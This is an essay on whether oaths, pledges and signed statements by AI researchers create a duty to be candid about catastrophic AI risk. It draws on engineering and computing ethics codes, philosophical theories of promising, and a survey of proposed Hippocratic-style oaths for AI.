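# Oaths, pledges and declarations by AI researchers, and whether they create a duty of candor about catastrophic risk

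## What professional codes do, and what AI researchers have instead

Doctors need a licence to practise by law, but researchers can train a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model without one. They take no common examination and answer to no disciplinary board. Yet many AI researchers and executives say in public that their work carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Over the past decade they have proposed oaths for their field, signed lists of principles and put their names to warnings. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have published safety pledges. All of these are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law required them.

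### What makes an occupation a profession

In medicine, law and licensed engineering, the state controls entry. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that it still takes a licensed physician to prescribe, a licensed attorney to appear in court and a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge, even if AI helps to draft the diagnosis or the contract. Entrants go through a common training and work under a professional code, the rules of conduct that an organised occupation adopts for itself. A body with legal powers can punish those who break the rules, at worst by taking away their licence. Members also have some standing to refuse an employer's order.

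That standing depends on everything else in the list. An employer who wants to build a bridge needs an engineer's signature and seal on the plans. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership society, forbids engineers to sign plans that fall short of engineering standards. If the employer insists, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. The employer can look for someone else to sign, but any licensed replacement faces the same choice. An employee without a licence who refuses an order has no such backing, because the employer can give the work to a colleague.

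### A rule that requires speech

Much of a professional code consists of prohibitions, but some rules require members to speak up. The best-known example in engineering is rule II.1.a of the NSPE code. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment "under circumstances that endanger life or property", the engineer must "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate".

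On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, unanimously recommended against launching the next morning. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Rule II.1.a requires an engineer overruled in this way to notify the employer or client (here NASA) of the danger, along with any other appropriate authority.

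The rule is narrower than it may look. It takes effect only after someone has overruled the engineer, so private doubts that the engineer never turned into a judgment do not trigger it. It also limits who must hear. Employers, clients and authorities are on the list, while the public and the people in danger are not, and nothing in the rule obliges an engineer to ring a newspaper. Confidentiality points the same way. NSPE forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent, except where the law or the code itself authorises or requires it. The duty to notify fits through that exception, but only as far as the "appropriate" authority. (A later rule, III.4, repeats the ban on disclosure without any exception, which leaves room for argument.)

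NSPE could not end anyone's career on its own. Its rule is enforceable because states have made it a condition of a licence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* requires licensed engineers to give notice when someone overrules their professional judgment and the public is in danger. The Iowa Legislature (2024) publishes a very similar rule in a chapter that describes the practice of engineering as a privilege, not a right.

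Engineers bound by a code can still be fired for speaking up. In one ethics case that NSPE examined, an engineer rejected a shipment of a product. The supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled the decision and, when the engineer went to senior management, fired the engineer for insubordination. The engineer then reported the danger to a federal agency. The code gave the engineer a reason to speak and a standard to cite afterwards, but it did not prevent the firing.

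Licensing does not cover all engineers either. State laws exempt some individuals and organisations, and in *Industrial Exemptions* NSPE says it wants to close this gap. Fourteen states have no exemption for industry, according to Musselman, Nelson and Phillips in *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States*. Some engineers in industry work without a licence, as AI researchers do, so AI researchers at private companies are less unusual than a comparison with doctors suggests.

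### What AI researchers have

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine and concluded that it "is not a formal profession". Doctors owe their patients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, because a system's users, the people it affects and the company that pays for it may all want different things. Mittelstadt also notes that companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders. Hospitals and the private firms that develop many new therapies face financial pressures too, but he argues that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding patients' interests, and that AI had no comparable framework when he wrote. Governments have since passed AI laws, which regulate AI systems and the companies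 that supply them but do not license the people who build them.

AI researchers have no equivalent of a doctor's patient, which matters a good deal for catastrophic risk. If a system could kill people on a large scale, nearly everyone has a stake in the truth about it, but hardly any of them are the researcher's clients.

The United States has tried licensing in software engineering, a neighbouring field, with little success. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998 (NSPE 2018), and a national examination followed in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs the licensing examinations for US engineers, dropped the examination after April 2019. When it announced the decision, 81 candidates had sat the examination in five years. Mittelstadt's suggestion that states license the developers of high-risk AI would have to overcome the same lack of interest.

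Computing does have membership societies with codes, but no one has to join one to work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its first guidelines on professional conduct in 1966, according to *The history of digital ethics* (2025). By 2018 the ACM had nearly 100,000 members, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*.

As written, ACM's current code (2018) goes further than the engineers' rule. Computing professionals must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", whether or not anyone has overruled them. If leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but only after careful assessment, because a misguided report can do damage. Professionals should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning, and where they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess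 it often or not deploy it. They must report any issue that might lead to major risk to "appropriate parties". In January 2019 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scholarly society, adopted almost the same text, with "AI professional" in place of "computing professional".

Neither society defines "appropriate parties". Most of the ACM principles also use "should" where the engineers' code uses "shall". According to TechHQ's *Do AI programmers need a Hippocratic oath?*, ACM changed many instances of "must" and "will" between drafts to make clear that these were principles to weigh, not rules.

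Confidentiality is harder still because the duty to keep it can conflict with the principle on harm. ACM holds that professionals should keep confidences unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's regulations or the code, and that even then they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities. Suppose a researcher holds a confidential test result showing that a model has a dangerous capability, and nobody has broken any rule. The researcher has to decide alone whether to follow the principle on harm, which favours reporting the result, or the principle on confidentiality, which favours silence.

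The larger difference from licensed engineering is in enforcement. The 2022 version of ACM's enforcement procedures covers complaints against members of the association and of its special interest groups. The chair of the ethics committee can drop a complaint at their sole discretion. If a case reaches a hearing before ACM's full council, three-fourths of all its members must agree that a violation probably occurred, and three-fourths must agree on the sanction. The possible sanctions include a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences, suspension, a ban on publishing with ACM and, gravest, expulsion. (The publishing ban might hurt an academic who depends on ACM conferences and journals more than expulsion would.) ACM also keeps proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, so the public might not find out if it punished a member for hiding a danger.

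ACM does sometimes use these powers. *Upholding ACM's principles* (2021) records a case in which repeated ethical violations led to loss of membership and a ban. But Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that discipline and expulsion under the previous code "didn't happen a lot". Expulsion also does not stop anyone from working, because, as Mittelstadt observes, leaving the society does not affect a person's ability to practise where there is no licence. ACM cannot expel a researcher who never joined, or a company. Mittelstadt also cites a study in which the code had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions.

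### Oaths, pledges, declarations and statements

In place of a binding code, AI researchers and companies have turned to four kinds of voluntary commitment.

- An oath is a solemn, usually public promise about one's own future conduct in a role, made in the first person. The Hippocratic oath of doctors is the usual model.
- A pledge is a public promise by a person or a company to do or refrain from particular things, without the solemn form of an oath. An example is the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, whose signers promised not to take part in developing such weapons.
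- A declaration of principles is a list of norms that signers endorse. It usually states what should happen without naming who must see to it. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and the Montreal Declaration are of this kind.
- A signed statement is a text that asserts something or calls for something, to which people add their names. The best-known case in AI is a single sentence from 2023 that described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

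A document's title does not always match its contents. *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) reports that 274 organisations and 3,806 individuals had signed the weapons pledge. Besides the signers' own promise, the pledge contains an appeal to governments, which is a signed statement under the definitions above. Readers therefore have to check whether each sentence commits the signer to anything.

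All four also differ from a professional code in how a person comes under them. The philosopher Michael Davis argues in *Ethics and engineering* that a person accepts the engineering code by claiming to be an engineer, so "I never promised to follow the code" is no excuse. Calling oneself an AI researcher has no such settled consequence. AAAI addresses its code to everyone who works in AI, but it can discipline only its members. For everyone else, much depends on what each person swore or signed and how it was worded.

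### Three strengths of candor

A duty of candor is an obligation to be truthful about something that matters to others. It can be weak or strong, and people who argue about whether AI researchers "owe the public the truth" often have duties of different strengths in mind.

The weakest form of the duty is a duty not to mislead. A surgeon who knows that one patient in fifty dies from an operation must not tell a patient that it carries no risk. This duty alone would let the surgeon say nothing about risk, but it rules out half-truths. The National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, tells engineers to avoid statements that misrepresent or omit a material fact.

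A stronger duty is to answer when asked. If a patient asks how often a surgeon has done an operation, the surgeon must answer truthfully, but doesn't have to tell a patient who never asks. Licensed engineers in Iowa owe their licensing board a similar duty. The Iowa Legislature's text requires them to be "forthright and candid" with the board on matters of professional conduct.

The strongest duty is to volunteer information. Before an operation, a surgeon must explain the serious risks so that the patient can decide. A surgeon who later discovers that a swab is still inside the patient must say so, even though the patient would never have thought to ask. The men in the Tuskegee syphilis study lacked this protection. From 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute studied Black men with syphilis. D'Agostino recounts that the researchers did not obtain the men's informed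 consent or offer them the available treatment. A right to have their questions answered would have done little for these men, because they did not know what to ask.

Similarly, people outside an AI company cannot ask about a worrying test result if they do not know that the test took place. The ACM code does contain a duty to volunteer information. Professionals should give "full disclosure of all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems", but again only to "the appropriate parties". Members should share technical knowledge with the public "as appropriate to the context and one's abilities", which leaves nearly everything to the member's judgment.

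So a researcher who believes that a system could cause a catastrophe has no patient, no licensing board and no enforceable rule like the one that binds engineers in Illinois. The researcher may have sworn an oath, signed a declaration or a warning, or may work for an employer that has made a public pledge. Does swearing or signing oblige the researcher to tell others the truth about catastrophic risk? If so, whom must the researcher tell, and is it enough not to mislead them, or must the researcher also answer questions, or speak before anyone asks?

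## When an oath, a pledge or a signature creates a duty

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company learns of unpublished test results suggesting that a new model could help someone cause mass deaths. A manager tells the researcher to say nothing until the launch. Before then, a legislator asks the researcher whether the company has found anything of this kind.

If a legislator questions a researcher who years earlier swore an oath, or signed a declaration or a warning about AI, lying would break even the weakest duty of candor, and refusing to answer would break a duty to answer when asked. A researcher with a duty to volunteer information would already have broken it by keeping quiet before the legislator got in touch. Leaving the law aside, the oath or signature creates only the duties that the researcher took on by swearing or signing.

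### Committing, asserting and calling on others

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people often use words to do something rather than to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of someone with the right authority making a person treasurer of a company just by saying so. Philosophers call such uses of words speech acts. Austin sorted them into five classes and called one of them "commissives". These acts, which include promising, vowing, pledging and swearing, commit the speaker to a course of action.

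In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Austin's student John Searle found the five classes muddled and proposed clearer tests, beginning with the purpose of the act. Someone who promises takes on an obligation, someone who describes represents how things are, and someone who gives an order tries to get the hearer to do something. The first also expresses an intention, the second a belief and the third a desire.

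Searle borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops in a supermarket from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. Suppose both include bacon, but the man bought pork chops. The detective can correct his mistake by changing his list, but the shopper can't. An assertion is like the detective's list, because if it doesn't match the world, the speaker should change the words. A promise is like the shopper's list, because the speaker has to change what they do. A request is also like the shopper's list, except that the listener is the one who has to act.

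A document about AI might include an assertion, such as "AI could kill millions of people", which a signer who stops believing it can withdraw. It might also call on someone else to act, as in "Governments should make companies publish their safety tests". A promise such as "I will report dangerous test results" is the only one of the three that commits the signer to particular conduct.

The wording of a statement helps show whether it is a promise, but doesn't settle the question. Someone who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has promised nothing, and "I will read that novel" can be a promise without containing the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise. So admitting that they never meant an oath does not release a researcher from it.

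### Why a promise obliges

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume found it mysterious that people could create an obligation just by willing one. He compared it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) surveys several ways philosophers have tried to explain it.

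Hume thought promising was a human convention. People who depend on one another all gain if everyone keeps their word, and they come to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. John Rawls, the twentieth-century American political philosopher, added an argument from fairness. Anyone who freely accepts the benefits of a just practice must follow its rules. Someone who breaks a promise has benefited from other people's trust without doing their part to maintain it.

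T. M. Scanlon, a later American philosopher, objected that a broken promise mainly wrongs the person who received it. He traced the duty to the expectations a promiser raises. His Principle F applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect something of them. The first person must know that the other wants assurance, aim to give it, and have good reason to think they have succeeded. Each must also know what the other knows and intends. The first person must then do what they led the other to expect, unless the other releases them or they have some special justification for not doing it.

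Scanlon's account seems to imply that if a friend has broken so many promises that a new one raises no expectations, the friend needn't keep it. That is hard to accept, and the same problem would arise for an AI company with a long record of broken pledges.

The philosophers Joseph Raz and David Owens treat promising as a power that people have over their own duties. Raz thinks people have this power because it is valuable in helping them cooperate and rely on one another. Owens thinks people often want authority over what others do for its own sake. If someone promises Owens a lift home, he gains the right to require the lift, and he can also waive it. Raz also thinks a promise gives the promiser both a reason to act and a reason to disregard most of the considerations against acting. On this view, a researcher who had promised to report dangerous results could not treat a manager's likely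 annoyance as a reason to stay silent.

These accounts can give different answers in the test case. Suppose the researcher swore an oath at a small ceremony the legislator has never heard of. The oath raised no expectation in the legislator, so she has no claim under Principle F. On Owens's account, she has a claim only if the oath gave her authority over the researcher. Rawls would ask whether the researcher was taking unfair advantage of a practice that everyone else upholds.

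### What an oath adds

Traditionally, a person who swore an oath called on God as a witness. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas distinguished oaths about the past or present, such as those witnesses swear in court, from oaths about what the swearer will do. In Scanlon's secular version, the swearer names something they hold dear and offers their devotion to it as a measure of their sincerity, since invoking it for an insincere claim would demean it.

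An oath also tends to bind for many years, whereas an everyday promise might cover one lift home. The swearer of an oath stakes their character on keeping it. A doctor who has sworn to serve the sick can't drop the oath because one patient was rude or failed to pay, whereas many ordinary bargains lapse when the other side breaks them. Solemnity may also strengthen the duty. Riedener and Schwind suggest in *The Point of Promises* that a man who swears to God and his mother that he will look after a neighbour's thyme has a somewhat stronger duty than one who says "fair enough, I'll water it, promise".

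*Contract as Vow or Oath* (Leib 2024) surveys practices from ancient China to the Talmud and finds that people typically swore oaths in exchange for something, and under threat of a sanction that some authority backed. An AI researcher's oath has no such backing if no licensing board enforces it. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes would have expected little from such an oath, because he thought that "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle mens ambition" unless people feared punishment.

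An oath's breadth is also a drawback, because the more of a person's working life the oath covers, the less it can specify about any one situation, such as a phone call from a legislator.

### From a signature to a duty of candor

With these distinctions in place, the case for thinking that a signature obliges someone to tell the truth about catastrophic risk looks like this:

1. The signer made a commitment and did not merely express a view.
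2. The commitment includes telling others about risk.
3. There is someone to whom the signer owes it.
4. No duty of confidentiality and no escape clause cancels it.

Therefore the signer owes that person candor about catastrophic risk.

If any premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, although the signer may still owe candor for another reason. The argument also doesn't determine how strong the duty is, because either a commitment to answer questions honestly or a commitment to publish every alarming result would satisfy the second premise.

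### Did the signer commit to anything?

Many signers could say that they never promised anything. A person who signs a warning that AI might kill everyone has stated a belief, and perhaps called on governments to act. Newspaper columnists regularly do both without taking on new duties at work.

One reply is that people often do more with words than the words state. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, though it has the form of a question about ability. Perhaps a researcher who signs a warning about the technology they are building implicitly promises to speak up if the danger becomes real. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who asks whether a smoker intends to quit may reveal a hope that the smoker will, without having suggested it. To suggest or promise something implicitly, a speaker must intend to do so and make that intention clear enough for the audience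 to recognise. Readers' hopes that the signers of a warning will blow the whistle therefore do not turn the signatures into promises to do so.

A better reply appeals to Principle F. Van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that this principle can bind people who have made no promise. Suppose that the researcher signed a warning and then told interviewers that the public could sleep soundly because insiders like them would raise the alarm. Unlike a signature alone, that looks like a deliberate attempt to assure people who want assurance.

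Some signers will have raised expectations without meaning to give a firm assurance. Scanlon has other, less demanding principles for such cases. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) notes that only Principle F requires people to do what they led others to expect. Under the other principles, they may instead warn the other person not to count on it, or compensate them for their losses. Nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so a signer who never intends to report anything should warn people of that.

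Even a plain assertion has some consequences. Someone who asserts a thing as fact can expect to be asked how they know it, and a signer who has changed their mind can withdraw the claim. But a researcher cannot honestly leave their name on a statement that the risk is grave while assuring a legislator that there is nothing to worry about. This establishes only a duty not to mislead, which the researcher owed the legislator even before signing.

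### Does the commitment cover telling people?

A researcher might have sworn to avoid harm or to benefit humanity in an oath that doesn't mention candor. Lawyers' oaths are more explicit and, according to *The Oath of Office* (2025), underscore the duty of candor to clients and even to adversaries. If an AI oath omits candor, a signer could reasonably conclude that they hadn't sworn to it.

Riedener and Schwind argue that a promise has a point, which is the reason for acting that the promiser communicates, openly or by implication, and that this point shapes what the promiser must do. If Alice tells Brandon that she will be at the pub at eight so that they can have a drink together, she has to stay for the drink, even though she explicitly promised only to be there at eight. Similarly, a promise to protect the public from dangerous AI could require a researcher to speak if silence would defeat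 the point of the promise.

The same theory can also excuse the researcher from disclosure. Suppose Eve promises to wear her red jacket so that Joel can spot her in a crowd. She may wear an equally conspicuous yellow coat instead if she tells him in good time. Similarly, if the point of the oath was to prevent deaths, a researcher who persuades the company to fix the model may have kept it without telling anyone outside. But a quiet fix is not enough if the point was to let the public judge the risk. General phrases such as "benefit humanity" fit either reading, and the signer can hardly be the only one to decide which applies.

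A sensible way to determine what a signer promised is to ask what people understood the words to mean when the signer endorsed them. In *Promising the Constitution*, the legal scholar Richard Re (2016) argues that the content of American officials' oath to support the Constitution, like that of other promises, depends on the public meaning of its words when the official swears it. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who signed a statement in 2017 isn't bound by whatever readers in 2026 would like it to mean.

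Well-informed people disagree about catastrophic risk, so it matters whose assessment of the danger counts. A researcher who has promised to report danger may privately think that the evaluation was badly designed and the risk small. Riedener and Schwind hold that a promiser's duty depends on what the person who received the promise would reasonably believe given the promiser's evidence. They describe a devout Christian who promises to help baptise a friend's daughter, then reads an atheist philosopher and loses her faith. If her friend would reasonably go on believing after hearing the same arguments, she still owes him the help. Likewise, the researcher's own doubts don't cancel the promise if a reasonable outsider with the same test results would be alarmed.

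### Can a person make a promise to humanity?

On a common view, every promise has a promisee, who can demand that the promiser keep it or release the promiser from it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which no one can give to a person who refuses it. The public never accepted the researcher's oath, most people have never heard of it, and eight billion people have no obvious way to waive it.

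Oaths of office suggest that an oath can create a duty even when its audience is very large. Re argues that an official's oath is a promise to millions of people, who relied on it when they put the official in power. He adds that it counts as a promise under most of the leading theories of promising, because the official voluntarily expresses a commitment, many people know about it and want it, and breaking it would betray their trust.

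The comparison is limited because officials receive power in return for their oaths, and voters could have chosen someone else. AI researchers aren't elected, and the public gave up nothing for their oaths. The analogy would be closer if lawmakers had held back from regulating AI because they trusted researchers' and companies' promises. Another part of Re's argument applies more easily to researchers. He thinks an oath of office helps even out an imbalance of power between those who govern and those who live with the results. People who know what a dangerous model can do have a similar advantage over people who don't.

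The missing acceptance may be less of a problem than it seems. Darwall himself requires only that the promisee not reject the promise. The philosopher Hallie Liberto goes further, using cases in which the promisee is absent or not yet determined to argue that acceptance can come after the duty begins. If so, the legislator could accept the oath on her constituents' behalf by asking her question. But James Stacey Taylor argues that accounts like Owens's cannot explain promises to absent people, who cannot exercise any authority.

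Rawls's approach suits an oath to humanity rather well. Van Roojen observes that if breaking a promise is wrong because it exploits a shared practice, then everyone who upholds the practice should have an equal right to complain. He counts this against practice accounts, because in ordinary life the person let down has a special standing to complain and to forgive. But when the oath is to humanity, it seems reasonable that everyone should have an equal right to complain.

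Fruh (2019), in *Promising's Neglected Siblings*, argues that oaths create obligations but differ in structure from promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers the candidates for the person to whom one swears a standard oath and finds none plausible. On this view, the researcher could be bound to speak without owing it to the legislator or anyone else. That would preserve the obligation but undermine the argument's conclusion that the signer owes candor to somebody. Leib, however, cites marriage vows and oaths of office as evidence that oaths can have beneficiaries with a claim to enforce them.

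A manager's instruction to keep quiet can't release a researcher from a promise made to the public, because the promise wasn't made to the manager. At most, the instruction creates a conflict between that promise and one the researcher made to the company.

### Confidentiality and escape clauses

The researcher probably promised, when joining the company, to keep its secrets. If that promise came before the oath, it may have priority. Riedener and Schwind imagine that Ottoline promises her bicycle to Bertrand and then to Ludwig. Bertrand should get it, because after the first promise she was no longer free to promise it to anyone else. Leib finds a similar limit in the Christian tradition, in which a vow could not interfere with an existing duty. The text the researcher signed may also allow exceptions, with a phrase like "where appropriate".

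But the order of events can't settle the whole question. If the researcher swore the oath as a student and joined the company afterwards, the same rule gives the oath priority. A promise also creates only a pro tanto obligation, meaning one that holds unless something weightier defeats it, and preventing mass deaths is among the weightiest reasons there are.

The purpose of the secrecy matters too. In another of Riedener and Schwind's cases, Ted and Rachel know that Josh will ask to borrow their car on Friday, and that they will be obliged to lend it because they have borrowed his for years. Ted promises Rachel that he will take the car to the mechanic on Wednesday, just so that it will be unavailable. Riedener and Schwind argue that this promise doesn't bind Ted at all, because helping someone dodge a duty is not a legitimate reason to do anything. A promise of silence has the same defect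 if the manager's only aim is to hide a danger from the people entitled to know about it. But companies also have better reasons for secrecy, because details of the evaluation might show a murderer how to use the model.

A researcher with a good reason for secrecy may still owe the legislator something short of full disclosure, just as Ottoline, who can't give Ludwig the bicycle, might owe him her unicycle. The researcher could tell the legislator that relevant test results exist and that she should demand them from the company, without describing what the model can do. A researcher who may not reveal even that much can say "I can't discuss that", though the legislator may well guess the truth from this answer. A duty of confidentiality is a reason to stay silent, but it doesn't permit the researcher to tell her that the tests found nothing.

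An escape clause is a stronger defense for withholding a risk than a confidentiality agreement, because it is part of the commitment itself. A signer who promised to disclose risks "where appropriate" never promised to disclose all of them. But the signer can't read the phrase as "when convenient", since nobody would have wanted a promise to disclose risks only when it suited the signer.

### A duty to warn without a promise

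Someone who finds that a bridge has collapsed should stop approaching cars, whether or not they have sworn to protect motorists. If an AI researcher has a similar duty to warn about catastrophic risk, it is unclear what an oath adds. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah held that a promise is evidence of an obligation that exists for other reasons. Leib describes an older religious view that a vow had to go beyond what was already obligatory, so a promise to warn people of mass death might not count as a vow.

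Riedener and Schwind think that a promise adds something even to an existing duty. Suppose that Brandon is emigrating and invites Alice, an old friend, to his farewell. She ought to go. If she also promises to go and then stays away, he can complain of a broken promise as well as of bad friendship. In their view, the promise strengthens her reason to go and protects it against more of the reasons for staying at home. For the researcher, such competing reasons might include a manager's displeasure or the loss of a bonus. Re replies to Atiyah on more practical grounds, arguing that even if an oath is only evidence of a duty, it still justifies other people in relying on the person who swore it.

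The duty to warn applies equally to a colleague who saw the same results and never signed anything. However, this general duty leaves open how strong the evidence must be, whether telling the company is enough, and how long a researcher may wait for the company to act. A well-drafted oath could answer those questions before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date.

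## Proposals for a Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners

Several people have tried to write an oath for those who build AI, usually modeled on the Hippocratic oath. The idea of a similar oath for scientists is older, and its best-known advocate was a physicist who feared nuclear weapons.

### Rotblat's oath for scientists

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) said that governments and companies sometimes conceal the purpose of research and mislead the public about it, and that scientists have a duty to expose them. He said whistle-blowing "should become part of the scientist's ethos", even though whistle-blowers could suffer severely for it. He also called for ethical guidelines, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath", which young scientists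 would take at the start of their careers.

In *The social conscience of scientists*, Rotblat (1999) recommended a pledge from the Student Pugwash Group in the United States, a student branch of the scientists' movement against nuclear war to which he belonged. Its signers promise to work for a better world, not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment, and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act. Rotblat thought that nobody who took the pledge could work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. His case for it cited the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who believed that scientists had a special responsibility partly because they could warn of future dangers. But the pledge does not require signers to warn or inform anyone, so a signer who learned that an employer was deceiving the public could quietly resign without breaking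 the pledge.

Physics World's *Nobel prize winner calls for ethics oath* describes a panel where Rotblat again urged scientists to sign an oath. At the same event, the astronomer Martin Rees pointed out that the failure of the X-ray laser, a US weapons project, would never have come to light if scientists had not told Congress. A weapons scientist who had taken the Pugwash pledge would have had a reason to leave the project, but the pledge did not call for telling Congress.

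Rotblat's campaign drew responses from scientists around the world, Times Higher Education reported, and British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* still invites people to sign. One of his critics, the biologist Lewis Wolpert, wrote in 2002 that scientists cannot foresee what their discoveries will lead to. The biologists who first cloned frogs in the 1960s, for example, were trying to find out whether cells lose genes as an embryo develops, and the clones were incidental. Wolpert also objected to experts making ethical decisions for everybody else. He thought scientists had only one responsibility beyond those of any citizen, which was to put their work "and its possible applications in the public domain".

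Wolpert, who opposed the oath, therefore wanted more candor than it required. But his rule suits research on dangerous technology less well than harmless research, because publishing everything about a weapon would include the instructions for making it.

### The AI oaths

In January 2018, Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, Brad Smith, and the head of its AI research, Harry Shum, suggested an oath in the foreword to *The Future Computed*, which set out the company's views on AI and society (Smith and Shum, 2018). They asked whether coders might one day swear a Hippocratic Oath as doctors do, and answered, "That could make sense" (quoted in GeekWire). Smith was firmer later, saying in Microsoft's *Technology ethics and the law grappling with our AI powered future* that the company had begun to call for such an oath and that students around the world were designing their own versions.

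Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published a full draft in TechCrunch the same year. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, by the lawyer John Frank Weaver (2020), reprints it next to its model, an oath that Louis Lasagna, a dean of medicine, wrote in 1964 and that many medical schools use. Etzioni kept much of Lasagna's language, extended the vow not to "play at God" to cover practitioners' technology, and added a clause on fairness and historical bias. He left out the doctors' promise that they will not be ashamed to say "I know not" and will call in colleagues when a patient needs someone else's skills. That promise is the nearest thing to an honesty clause in the medical text, and it would have suited AI practitioners, who often cannot predict what their systems will do.

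In some of Etzioni's other lines, the practitioner promises how the software will behave, as in "My AI will prevent harm whenever it can". An engineer can promise to try to make this happen, but one who swears that it will happen may break the oath through no fault of their own.

Weaver also describes an oath for software developers that Phillip Laplante, a professor of software engineering, based on the nurses' Nightingale Pledge in 2004. Students at The Academy.ai, a school in Barcelona, sign a contract promising to "disobey unjust requests" and to benefit humanity "at all costs". Weaver considers this contract more altruistic than is realistic, or even desirable. In his own ten-point version, developers promise to understand how their work functions "in all ways" and to be able to explain how it produces any particular output. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, so its developers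 could not keep the oath.

These drafts mostly concern privacy, bias and harm to individuals, but Nikolaos Siafakas, a professor of medicine at the University of Crete, starts from extinction in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021). He reasons that AI may reach human-level intelligence within decades and then improve itself until it far exceeds us. People might then lose control, so he argues that scientists have to work out how to control such a system before it exists. He thinks they would do so faster if each felt personally responsible, and that medicine shows how an oath can create that sense of responsibility. Earlier oaths for scientists failed, he suggests, perhaps because they came after the atomic bomb, when nobody could stop the arms race, but an oath for AI could still come in time.

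The medical part of this argument is the weakest. Siafakas credits the Hippocratic Oath with a tremendous effect on medical ethics, but he admits that it did not prevent the crimes of Nazi doctors or the Tuskegee study. Medicine has both an old oath and a strong ethical tradition, but we can't infer from this which produced the other. He also lists eleven benefits of an AI oath, beginning with greater awareness of lethal threats among the public and politicians, but in the oath itself scientists promise to share their knowledge only with "colleagues and peers".

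Three more texts appeared in 2025 and 2026. *The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (Gams, 2025) is written for researchers in every field and uses AI as one example. Matjaž Gams, a computer scientist in Slovenia, drew on large language models to adapt the medical oath, and he was mainly worried about misinformation and false science. Unlike the other drafters, he explains each promise and gives cases. For example, he says developers of a new AI system should bear in mind a "slight chance of the program going astray" and take precautions.

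*AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath* (Suskind, 2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath," named after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned that AI could escape human control. Dana Suskind, a surgeon, had the idea while watching her son recite an oath at medical school. One of its promises addresses the danger Hinton describes: "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." An engineer who took this seriously would need good evidence that people could control a new model before helping to build it. Suskind presents the oath as a starting point for people who know the field better than she does.

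The Oxford Oath comes from theologians at the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), which held a workshop with technologists, policymakers and scholars on 22 and 23 September 2025 (OCTAI, *Looking Ahead*, 2025). Lyndon Drake, a chaplain and researcher at Oxford, explains in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (2026) that people in the AI industry had approached the university's theology faculty for ethical guidance, and that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had also proposed an oath. By June 2026 the group was inviting signatures to an open letter that doubles as the oath's preamble. It planned to spend some months on the oath itself, because an oath ought to last, and then form a fellowship of people who had sworn it.

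### What the swearers promise to tell people

The words on honesty take up little room in any of these texts.

| Oath | Closest words to a promise of candor | Who would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Student Pugwash pledge | None | Nobody |
| Laplante, 2004 | "hold in confidence all information that comes to my knowledge" | Nobody |
| Etzioni, 2018 | "gladly share such knowledge as is mine" | Later scientists and engineers |
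| Weaver, 2020 | "Be able to explain how my work functions" | Not stated |
| Siafakas, 2021 | "always declare my conflicts of interest" | Not stated |
| Gams, 2025 | "communicate my findings honestly and transparently" | Scientists and the public |
| Suskind, 2025 | "be transparent about what data my systems use" | Not stated |
| Oxford draft, 2026 | "demonstrate honesty in how I describe my work" | Anyone who hears the description |

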